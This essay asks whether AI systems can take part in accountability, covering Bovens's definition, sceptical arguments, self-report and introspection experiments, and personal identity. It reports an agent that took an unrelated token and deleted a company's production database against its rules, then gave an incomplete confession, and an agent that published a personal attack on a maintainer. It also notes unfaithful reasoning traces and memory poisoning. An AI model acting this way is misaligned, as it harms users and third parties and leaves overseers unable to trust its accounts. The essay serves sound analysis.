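# What Accountability Requires of the Accountable, and Whether AI Systems Can Supply It

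## What accountability is, and why AI systems are said to lack what it needs

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct and another can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. Courts, audit offices, parliaments, professional bodies and employers depend on some version of it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this old subject newly contested, because organisations now use software to make many decisions that officials used to make, and because some AI systems plan and carry out long tasks with hardly any supervision. Many writers argue that such systems cannot take part in accountability because nobody can find them again after the event, they cannot explain themselves, and they have nothing to lose. Others reply that accountability requires less than this, or that legal and organisational arrangements can make up for what a system lacks.

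The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces it to 1085, when William I made England's property holders declare what they owned. The relationship has since reversed, and authorities now answer to citizens.

Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to settle whether a given official or agency is subject to it. His definition has an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a minister or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This excludes press releases, which are addressed to nobody in particular, and statements that their authors were free to withhold. Publishing all the files is not enough either,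 because no forum has to examine them.

The word "may" matters because, for Bovens, the possibility of consequences, whether or not any follow, separates answering to a forum from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because in many countries an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, has no formal power to punish but can still be very effective at getting wrongs corrected.

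*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Work on AI, however, keeps returning to Bovens's version. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), starts from it and distinguishes accountability from transparency and responsibility. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, divides accountability into a request for information, a discussion and a sanction, and credits these three parts to writers from Mulgan in 2000 through Bovens to Novelli and colleagues in 2024. He finds all three in the Magna Carta of 1215, under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and the barons could use armed force if he refused.

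### One refused claim

Suppose a public office refuses a woman's claim for a disability benefit on the mistaken ground that she never sent a medical form. We leave open for now whether an official or an AI system made the decision.

An auditor might review her case before she complains, by checking a sample of refusals against the rules. This works only if the office kept a record of who or what made each refusal and which documents were on file at the time. The auditor must also be able to understand the record and to report errors without the office's permission. If the file is good enough, nobody has to find the original decision-maker. The auditor usually can't order anything, though. Bovens points out that audit offices expose waste and suggest improvements, and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

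Recourse is the claimant's own means of getting the decision corrected or the loss compensated. She must learn that her claim was refused and why, or she cannot know that the form is the problem. She must then reach someone with the authority to reopen the file and the money to pay the arrears. That person can reopen the file and pay her even if the first decision-maker has left, feels no regret, or was a machine that the office has since switched off. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies, drawn from earlier work on public services: redress, compensation, sanction, and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. A third party can supply redress and compensation, but the guarantee is harder to supply because whoever decides the next claims has to decide them differently.

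If the office stands by its refusal, the case goes to review, for example by a tribunal. The office must then give reasons, and they should be the actual reasons for the decision, not better ones composed for the hearing. The tribunal must be able to ask follow-up questions, understand the answers and rule against the office without suffering for it. The claimant needs a chance to put her side.

The last step is sanction. Suppose the tribunal finds that the office routinely ignores late forms, and a regulator fines the office or the office disciplines an official. Sanction requires that the party that acted still exists and that the forum can recognise it as the same party. The party must also have something the forum can take away, such as pay, a post, a reputation or permission to operate, and the prospect of losing it must affect what the party does. The earlier steps require less of the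 decision-maker. But Kun adds that the threat of sanction also makes an actor turn up and answer, so a party with nothing to lose may weaken the questioning as well as the punishment.

### What accountability is not

Many things can cause the refusal without owing anyone an account of it. A power cut, for example, might have wiped the scanned form. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a passenger leaves a bus seat empty and two strangers meet across it and later marry. The passenger helped bring about the marriage, but no forum will ask the passenger to explain it. People can also be accountable for things they did not cause. Ministers routinely answer to parliament for errors they neither made nor knew about.

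Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. Lechterman (2021) explains in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that its relation to accountability is disputed. On one prominent philosophical view, accountability requires responsibility and also that it be fair to demand an answer or impose a penalty. A person whose moral faculties have been blunted by long trauma might therefore be responsible for a crime but not fully accountable for it. Writers on computing have tended instead to allow for accountability without responsibility. Lechterman reports Floridi and Sanders's position that an AI system cannot be responsible, since it lacks the relevant intentional states (roughly, beliefs, intentions and the like), but can be accountable, since people can modify or delete it. He also cites Nissenbaum, for whom a person can owe an account of what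 a subordinate, a pet or a device did.

Floridi and Sanders's sense of accountability is thin by Bovens's standard. When engineers take a faulty lift out of service, the lift has not accounted for anything. Modifying or deleting an AI system could count as the consequences at the end of the accountability process, but it does not settle who explains and who answers questions.

Legal liability is a consequence that a legal rule attaches to an event or an act, often a duty to pay. The benefit office may owe arrears under a statute even though nobody there was to blame and no forum asked for reasons. A minister may lose her post after hostile questions in parliament without being liable to pay anything.

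It also matters whom the actor answers to. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which, according to one published assessment, answers very well to the governments that authorise it and very badly to the people its decisions affect. A benefit system could similarly provide detailed logs to the managers who bought it but only a form letter to the claimant.

### The sceptical argument

The case against AI systems as parties to accountability has a simple form.

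1. An accountability mechanism works only if the parties to it have certain capacities.
2. Current AI systems lack those capacities.
3. So current AI systems cannot be parties to an accountability mechanism.

Accountability is usually said to require an independent judge and an actor that persists, can explain itself, and has stakes (something it can lose that bears on what it does). Some writers add that the actor must care about the people it has affected, or be able to apologise to them.

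An early version of the claim that AI systems cannot be accountable predates modern AI by decades. A slide that IBM reportedly used in staff training in 1979 states in capitals that "a computer can never be held accountable", and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". The evidence for the slide's date and origin is weak, because it rests on the word of the person who had the page. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post from February 2017, apparently the first, which attributed it to an internal training course. Someone had found the page among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archive searched several times without finding a copy, but this proves little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*,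 an article on IBM's website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but it is a later quotation and doesn't independently confirm the source.

The slide's argument also depends on an unstated assumption that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it. Without that assumption, a computer's inability to answer for a decision does not show that it must not make one. For example, a benefit office could let software decide claims and make a named official answer for every refusal.

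Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent statement of this view in *No One to Blame*. They argue that some failures of accountability arise because AI systems "lack the very capacities that accountability presupposes", whereas earlier research treated failures as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove. They say an AI system cannot be sued or imprisoned and cannot feel remorse. It has no consciousness, no concept of punishment and no ability to learn from sanctions, and better engineering will not change this. Kun's claim is milder. He writes that people too often cannot question, debate with or sanction today's AI, and he blames weak mechanisms, which stronger ones could replace. He proposes that a "responsible party" answer to the forum on the system's behalf.

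The evidence for the stronger claim comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who coded passages from 15 publications and from interviews with 27 AI professionals. These passages are good evidence of what scholars and practitioners believe. One engineering manager, for example, observed that nobody can put an algorithm in jail. But a claim such as "no ability to learn from sanctions" needs a test of actual AI systems, which the study doesn't provide. Another interviewee compared AI to a dog that bites someone, in which case the victim sues the owner. The comparison is right about who pays, but it doesn't show that AI can't learn from sanctions, since dogs do learn from correction.

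The phrase "AI system" also covers several things with different lifespans. A model is the set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how the system responds. An instance is one running copy of a model. An agent is a system of instances, memory and tools that pursues a task. If software refused the disability claim, the instance that read the file may have stopped seconds later, while the same model went on to process the next thousand claims. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) holds that language models in the role of adviser "lack a stable subject", which is plausible for an instance but much less so for a model. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that human accountability relies on "identity friction", the difficulty of becoming somebody else, whereas an agent under sanction might clone itself and return with new credentials. The purpose of identifying an agent also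 varies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) separates thin identity, which links an AI system's action to a responsible human or organisation, from thick identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals.

### Where the argument is ambiguous

The conclusion follows only if the capacities in the first premise are the same ones that AI systems are said to lack in the second. The two sets of capacities can differ in three ways.

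The claim that AI "lacks what accountability needs" is incomplete unless it specifies the AI system's role. An actor must persist over time and have something at stake, while a reviewer must be independent, and these requirements can conflict. A tribunal member who stood to lose money if the claimant won would have to step down. So if an AI system really has nothing to lose, that counts against it as the official who refuses claims, but might count in its favour as the one who reviews them. However, a forum in one relation is often an actor in another. Bovens describes chains in which a minister is forum to the civil servants below and actor before the parliament above, and a tribunal too may have to justify its rulings to a higher court. A reviewer therefore needs no stake in the case, but may need one in doing its job properly.

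The capacity is also ambiguous because it can be defined functionally or phenomenally. A functional definition identifies a capacity by its causes, its effects and its role in behaviour. A phenomenal definition includes felt experience, so nothing without consciousness can have the capacity. For example, a driver who gets a parking fine minds it in the functional sense if it puts him in a state that leads him to park elsewhere. He minds it in the phenomenal sense only if it also feels unpleasant. A driver who pays, feels nothing and never parks there again minds only in the functional sense. Another driver who is angry all evening but parks in the same spot the next morning has the feeling without the effect.

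Sceptical writing often moves between claims about what AI systems experience and claims about how they function. Nguyen and colleagues list both consciousness, which is a matter of experience, and learning from sanctions, which is functional and which an experiment could test. They then treat it as logically necessary that sanctions have nothing to work on if an actor cannot "understand, experience, or internalize consequences". That follows if sanctions work by being felt, but not if they work by changing what the actor does next. In the second case, sanctions could work on a system that experiences nothing, provided its behaviour changes in the right way. Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist and bioethicist, writes in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) that an agent can simulate regret but cannot "truly bear sanction". This could mean that sanctions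 don't hurt the agent or that they don't change its behaviour. Whether any accountability mechanism requires consciousness is a separate question from whether AI systems have it.

Cranefield and Oren show how far a purely functional view of accountability can go. They treat software as more than an object of scrutiny, and ask what an agent would need in order to give accounts, demand them and improve as a result. In their invented example, robots from several countries bring relief after an earthquake, and one delivers its supplies hours late. The human operator asks why it took the longer route. It replies that another robot was carrying out a rescue in the way, and that it then met an obstacle missing from its map. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. It answers that its rules allowed one only if the map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The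 operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots and sends a large drone with the urgent supplies. The exchange includes an account, questions, a judgement and a remedy, and none of these depends on whether the robot feels anything. But the scenario assumes that the robot's stated reasons are its real ones, which is much of what a sceptic would doubt.

The last ambiguity is whether the system must have the capacity itself or whether an institution may supply it. Organisations are the obvious precedent, since they can bear sanctions without a body to jail or a mind to feel remorse. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept the liability of corporate bodies in civil, administrative and even criminal law, though they usually exempt public bodies from criminal liability. Forums like this arrangement because they do not have to find the guilty individual among the many people who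 contributed to a decision.

Proposals for AI follow the same pattern. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman slave could manage. The law would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports two models from the debate among economists and lawyers, which it credits to Hadfield and Koh. One ties every agent to a legally responsible human, and the other gives the agent legal personhood and assets to pay judgments with.

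Some theorists go further and deny that accountability is a capacity at all. Nguyen and colleagues treat it as a status that institutions confer, like a company directorship, which nobody gains through expertise alone. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise treats it as a standing within human "scorekeeping", the practice of keeping track of who has committed themselves to what. Both works conclude that this does not help AI systems, even though people can confer a status on whatever they choose. According to Nguyen and colleagues, institutions confer the status on those they expect to be able to perform the role. *Asymmetric Communication* excludes machines because their outputs enter the scorekeeping but the machines themselves keep no score. Both accounts therefore make the status depend on a capacity, and one can again ask whether that capacity is functional and whether it has to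 be the system's own.

A much-discussed incident shows why it matters whether AI systems can be accountable. In early 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for autonomous AI agents, offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, turned the code down, the agent researched him and published a personal attack on its blog. For more than a week nobody could identify the person running the agent, who then contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own. Nguyen and colleagues' framework lists 20 conditions of unaccountability. They use OpenClaw to illustrate it and report finding 17 of the conditions there, several of them in this incident. In response to the incident, Schiavi proposes requiring a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises what an agent may do and answers for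 it afterwards.

Such a rule would have given Shambaugh someone to question. It would not have made the agent a party to the exchange, so a sceptic can accept the rule without giving up any premise. But if the agent had a fund in its own name, a forum could take something from the agent itself. Whether the loss would matter to the agent or change what it did next depends on how the agent works, which the registration papers do not establish.

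## Giving an account

In Bovens's definition, an actor's first duty is to explain and justify its conduct. Sceptics doubt that a language model can do this, because its answer to "why did you do that?" is more generated text. How much this doubt matters depends on whether the forum wants a record of what happened, a causal explanation, or the actor's reasons for acting.

In the case of the refused disability claim, the record would show which documents were on file, what the decision-maker opened and when the refusal went out. A causal explanation might be that a scanner stored the woman's medical form under another claimant's number. The reasons are what the decision-maker believed and counted in favour of refusing, in this case that no form had arrived.

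Someone's reasons for acting can also differ from reasons that would justify the act. Suppose an official refused the claim because he disliked the woman's surname, and noticed the missing form afterwards. He could cite the form in his defence, but it was not why he refused. Software has reasons in a functional sense if some factor it processed caused its decision, so that it would have decided otherwise without that factor.

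The word "account" has long covered more than one of these things. Cranefield and Oren cite Schedler's distinction between financial accounts, which follow set standards of classification and accuracy, and narrative accounts, or "legitimating tales", which excuse or justify questionable behaviour. A legitimating tale is harder to check than a ledger entry, which an auditor can compare with a receipt, and the person telling the tale usually wants something from the listener.

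### What audit, recourse and blame need

An auditor most needs the record, and needs a causal explanation to recommend a repair, but often doesn't need reasons. In Cranefield and Oren's invented earthquake-relief operation, a mapping drone crashes on a cold day. The inquiry finds that its battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country, and the operator sends every drone a corrected battery curve. The inquiry doesn't need the drone's reasons to find this fault. A few days later, several more drones fail because the operator had postponed their maintenance to fit in more mapping flights. This time the supervisor examines how the operator made that decision, and learns that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician.

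The record is usually enough for recourse, since the claimant can correct a mistake about her form without learning anyone's motives. That changes if she complains that the office refused her for a forbidden reason, such as her nationality, because then the wrong lies in the reason itself.

Blame depends much more on reasons. An official who misread a date, one who never looked at the file and one who wanted the woman to suffer would all send the same letter, but most people would judge them very differently. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* argues that deciding who is to blame for harm from an AI system requires different information from deciding who must pay compensation, and that answering one question does not settle the other. If so, a system's inability to state its reasons might make blame impossible to assign but not affect the claimant's compensation.

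### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live copy its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the event at length the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

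By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single delete request. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The volume held the production data, and the backups disappeared with it, all in nine seconds.

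Crane then asked the agent why it had done it. The agent began by quoting an instruction never to guess, then wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands the user had not requested, and added, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane called the answer a confession and described it as "the agent on the record, in writing".

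Railway received the deletion request, so its version is the closest thing to independent log evidence. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that the agent found a valid token on the user's machine and that the request deleted a production volume. But Crane wrote that the deletion had also wiped the backups and that PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old copy, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway has since recovered all the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident-database entry with AI-generated text, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. Crane and Railway each had a commercial interest in how readers divided the blame, so the agent's full session log would be better evidence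 than either post.

### What the confession was evidence of

Some statements in the confession are easy to check. Railway's account confirms the deletion. A session log would list any documentation the agent opened. Crane writes that the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules.

The claim about guessing is much harder to check. Mistaking the volume for a staging volume would be careless, while deleting it after registering that it held production data would be much worse. Anyone assigning blame has to know which happened. But Crane's post includes nothing the agent wrote before the deletion, and the request that reached Railway contained only a token and the volume's identifier. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* accordingly warned readers to be cautious about details that came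 from the chatbot.

The confession is also a poor guide to what went wrong. It leaves out the token, although an auditor would probably want to know first that the agent took this credential from an unrelated file and used it for something else. The rule it quotes covers destructive git commands, which change a project's stored code history. The deletion wasn't a git command, but the agent made the rule fit by calling the deletion "far worse than a force push". Someone who read only the confession would conclude that the agent had broken all its rules, and would not learn that the token was too powerful or that Railway's delete function had no undo.

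Critics think the agent confessed because the question called for a confession. Crane asked it to explain something it had plainly done wrong, and a model trained to be helpful would be expected to reply with a fluent admission. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* argues that the agent could list the rules it had broken because they were in its context window, the text that a model has in front of it when it writes. The article adds that the right question would also get the agent to confess to killing John F. Kennedy. Live Science points to earlier studies in which AI agents were sycophantic. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* doubts that a chatbot can assign blame accurately, and takes so forceful a confession as a hint that the user made the mistake. In a similar case, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that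 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then expressed remorse, though whether such remorse amounts to an apology is a separate question.

Explanations of this kind can still be useful. According to tianpan.co's *LLM Self-Debugging* (2026), a model that explains a single output tends to describe what it would typically do, which may not be what it did this time. But a model that summarises a long log of its own actions is doing something closer to reading comprehension. The summary may save a reader hours of work, and the reader can check it against the log. A second model given the same log could presumably write an equally good summary, and if so, the first model's summary is no evidence that it has special knowledge of why it acted.

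The Daily WTF goes further and asserts that a language model "cannot explain its reasoning" at all. Researchers have tested parts of this empirical claim.

### Experiments on self-report

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report what drives their choices when they can't infer it from common sense or their own past answers. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. One character, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each of the five attributes, so a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on 50 choices per character. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

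The researchers next had each model make 50 new choices per character, and used logistic regression to estimate how heavily it weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for the smaller model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the same models without the training, whose answers could only be guesses, the correlations were .10 and −.01. The trained models' reports were therefore partly accurate, but they also got a lot wrong, since a correlation of .54 means that the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights.

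After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to .74 and .75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not given them, raising the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to have shown introspection. The training that gave a model a preference may also have taught it to describe that preference without introspecting. The reports also concern general tendencies rather than individual decisions, so a model in the benefit office might state correctly that it gives little weight to late forms and still be wrong about why it refused a particular claim.

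In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for a more direct link between a model's internal state and its description of that state. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept such as "dust" or "poetry", then added it to the model's activity while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he knew the right answer.

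Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report of its own state must be accurate. It must also depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report inside the model, not by the model reading its own earlier output and drawing conclusions. The model must also in some way represent the state to itself, beyond having an impulse to say the word. Lindsey could test this last condition only indirectly, by requiring the model to report an injected thought before it had mentioned the concept.

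With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed to notice one in 100 trials with no injection, so a "yes" was good evidence of an injected concept. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, about the highest compatible with that result, a correct detection would be some six times as likely as a false one. The model usually missed injected concepts, which made a "no" weak evidence that none was present. In one trial where the concept was "ocean", it denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey warns that the detail around a correct detection, such as a thought seeming "overly intense", may be embellishment.

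Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to confessions. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's answer as if the model had written it. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity from before the word appeared, it accepted the word as its own. So its reply about the word depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text.

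This matters for a dispute on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in the thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, which Crane opened as jeremyccrane. One commenter argued that a model has no access to its earlier thoughts beyond what it wrote down, so it can only make up reasons afterwards. Lindsey's result counts against the strong form of that argument. But it also gives a forum reason for caution, because it means that someone who can alter a model's internals can get it to admit to something it didn't do.

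Later work suggests that models can do better than 20 per cent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Rivera and Africa gave models a little extra training. The best detection rate was 95.5 per cent on concepts that the training had not included, with 71.2 per cent of concepts correctly named and no false alarms. The paper also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who replicated the injection experiment in open-source models and examined a more modest explanation, that the model merely registers its input text as unusual.

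These experiments show that a model's statements about itself are sometimes related to its internal workings, but they don't establish that an agent can explain why it deleted a database. Planted weights and single injected concepts are much simpler than the mixture of instructions, files and error messages behind an action in a long coding task.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This has an advantage over a confession because the model writes it before anyone has asked an accusing question. But it isn't a transcript of the computation. Plunkett and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* for the finding that chains of thought do not always reflect what drove the output. Studies of this kind typically check whether a model mentions, unprompted, the main factors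 that influenced its answer. A model could fail such a test and still name the right factor when asked, so the results on written reasoning and self-report do not contradict each other.

Developers could also spoil this evidence through training. Plunkett and colleagues note that researchers widely consider it unsafe to train leading models directly on their chains of thought, because this could encourage deception. They suggest training models to describe themselves accurately instead. In a related approach, Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, quoting MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI researchers can make a model produce a "confession" in which it describes its work on a task and usually admits any misconduct. A source that is right most of the time could be very useful to an auditor who samples thousands of cases, but a tribunal deciding one disputed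 case could not rely on it alone.

### People invent reasons too

Several commenters in the Hacker News thread objected that the critics were holding the agent to a standard that people fail to meet. One cited Roger Sperry's split-brain experiments, in which the brain made up justifications for decisions it had never made. Another replied that we can learn little about healthy brains from highly damaged ones.

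Evidence on how well ordinary people can report what influences their decisions is mixed. Plunkett and colleagues cite studies in which people did poorly, including Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 work, and more recent ones in which they did well. The highest correlation found between the weights people report and the weights they use is about .80. Models trained to report their own weights came close to that, while models without that training fell well short. The comparison is rough, because it sets the best human result against models that had trained on the correct answers to similar questions.

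So it is too simple to say that people can explain themselves and AI systems cannot. But the objection doesn't support Crane's reading of the confession, because it gives no reason to accept an agent's testimony unchecked. If people often invent reasons, that is a good argument for checking what they say, as courts and auditors already do by comparing testimony with documents and other witnesses.

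Another commenter described a company whose staff assume after every incident that they will be just as stupid tomorrow as they are today, so they never accept "be more careful" as a remedy. Railway's response fits this rule. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway extended the delay to requests like the one the agent sent. To do this, Railway had to know what had happened and what had allowed it, but not what the agent believed.

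### Logs, reruns and weights

An AI system can be much easier to audit than a person, both for establishing what happened and for answering many questions about what caused it. A coding agent acts by issuing commands, and software can store each one with the text that came before it, whereas nobody can store everything an official read, heard and thought before making a decision.

An auditor can also run an AI system again. Plunkett and colleagues gave each model 5,000 new choices to find out what it was weighing, which is more than any official would agree to work through. The benefit office could resubmit the refused claim with the form dated a week earlier, or with a different surname, and see whether the decision changed. This would reveal which factors made the difference even if the model could not describe them, so it could uncover a forbidden reason that the model's own explanation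 would omit.

The same method could test the PocketOS confession. With a saved session, an investigator could restart the agent many times from the moment before the deletion, with the volume plainly labelled as production data. If the agent usually stopped, that would support the claim that it had mistaken the volume for a staging one. If it usually went ahead, the confession would look wrong on the point that matters most for blame. The investigator would need many runs because a model's output can vary between runs. The added label might also make the agent more cautious.

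All this depends on someone having kept the log. Cranefield and Oren suggest that an agent that may have to answer for a task should plan for this beforehand, for example by choosing a method that includes logging, and should decide during the task what information to store. But this lets the agent control what a forum can find out later. A forum that doubts the agent's word would be safer if the operator set the logging rules in advance and the agent could not change them.

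The auditor also needs access to the evidence, which may be split among several organisations. In the PocketOS case, Railway received the delete request, PocketOS had the files and the project rules, and Anthropic had the model's weights. One Hacker News commenter complained that popular coding agents hide their chains of thought from users. According to Fox, whom Cranefield and Oren cite, an institution that merely releases information it already has provides "opaque" transparency, and new information about its conduct comes out only when somebody can demand explanations. Who should have that power over an AI developer depends partly on who can be trusted to judge independently.

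Access to the weights helps less than one might expect, because although they contain everything the model learned, Plunkett and colleagues write that researchers are only beginning to work out what individual neurons and circuits do. It is also easy to mistake a description for an explanation. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an agent that carries on past the limit of its authorisation. An observer might write that the agent cared more about success than about the limit. If the agent had stopped, the same observer might have written that it understood the limit and chose to respect it. Both stories sound plausible after the event, and to choose between them an auditor would need a test that could have come out the other way.

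## Continuity over time

Forums usually judge conduct months or years after it happened, so holding someone to account normally involves claiming that the party now answering questions is the one that acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) describes a common assumption that we may hold a person responsible for a past action only if that person is identical to the one who performed it. "Identical" here means the same person, however much that person has changed since.

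The assumption that whoever answers for an act must be the one who did it fits punishment better than compensation. A dead man's estate pays his creditors, but nobody serves the rest of his prison sentence. Money from any source can cover a creditor's loss, whereas many people think that only the wrongdoer can deserve punishment. A threat of punishment also does little to deter a would-be offender who doesn't care what happens to the person who would be punished.

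A forum can usually take a human being's identity for granted, because each person has one body and bodies don't divide. But a developer can copy an AI system, merge it with another, retrain it or switch it off, sometimes all in one day.

### Locke and Parfit on desert

John Locke tied identity to accountability at the end of the seventeenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* quotes his definition of a person as a "thinking intelligent Being" that can consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. He also called "person" a "Forensick Term", a term of courts and judgement used to assign actions and their merit to agents who are capable of law, happiness and misery.

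Locke held that sameness of consciousness, not of body or soul, makes someone the same person, and readers usually take this to mean memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that, on this view, I am justifiably accountable only for actions I remember performing. Locke asked how punishing a man for deeds in an earlier life, of which he could have no consciousness, would differ from creating him miserable.

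In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid showed that the memory test of identity can produce an awkward result. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. Later, as an officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. *Personal identity* (Ayers, 1998) credits Reid and Berkeley with the broader complaint that memory links seem both insufficient and unnecessary for continuity.

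Both parts of that complaint become practical problems with software. An operator can delete the entry in which an agent recorded a refusal, and the agent would no longer be accountable for that refusal under the memory test. The operator can also copy the entry into a second agent, which would "remember" a refusal it never made. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds that hostile text in an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long after the agent came across it. A forum that relies on an agent's memory therefore has to find out where each entry came from.

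In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used imaginary cases to argue that identity matters less than people suppose. In one, a surgeon transplants each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both of the people who wake up have his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be him. Yet each is as strongly linked to him as a sole survivor would have been. Parfit concluded that what matters is this psychological link of memory, intention and character, which one person can have with two successors.

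Suppose the man had committed a murder before the operation. If only someone identical to the murderer can deserve punishment, both successors go free, and anyone able to divide can escape any sentence by doing so. If desert depends on the psychological links instead, both successors deserve punishment for a murder that one man committed. Human courts never have to choose between these results, but a court that wanted to punish an AI agent might have to, since anyone with access to the agent's files can divide it.

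Parfit's other cases concern gradual change. He imagined a range of operations, from one that would replace a few of his cells to one that would leave someone just like Greta Garbo, and argued that there need be no exact point in the range at which he would cease to exist. People also change gradually in ordinary life, though less drastically. Parfit describes a man of ninety, a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thought that this man might no longer deserve punishment, and that a convict deserves less punishment as his links to his earlier self weaken. By the same reasoning, if a developer kept retraining an AI system, the system would deserve less and less punishment for its early conduct, though no single update would have ended its responsibility.

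In *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, Gurba (2023) reports that Eric Olson and David Shoemaker argue that being numerically the same individual is irrelevant to moral responsibility, and that psychological continuity may matter instead. Gurba disagrees and holds that any account of identity over time has ethical implications. If Olson and Shoemaker are right, a forum can ask whether the particular links its purpose requires are still in place, without deciding whether today's system is the same one as last spring's.

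### Which AI did it?

When software refuses a disability claim, at least six things could be "the AI that did it". The weights are the most obvious candidate, but Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects them in favour of a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his reasons: the weights define an abstract function that stays the same during a conversation, while the party to the conversation changes, and the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts.

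A running copy on particular hardware is at least a physical thing. But a company may process successive messages of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may serve many conversations at once. So there may be no single machine that corresponds to whatever read the woman's file.

The conversation is a better match. Beckmann and Butlin favour the "virtual instance", the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Chalmers prefers the "thread", which can continue through a change of model. If a service switches to a stronger model halfway through a difficult claim, there are two virtual instances but only one thread.

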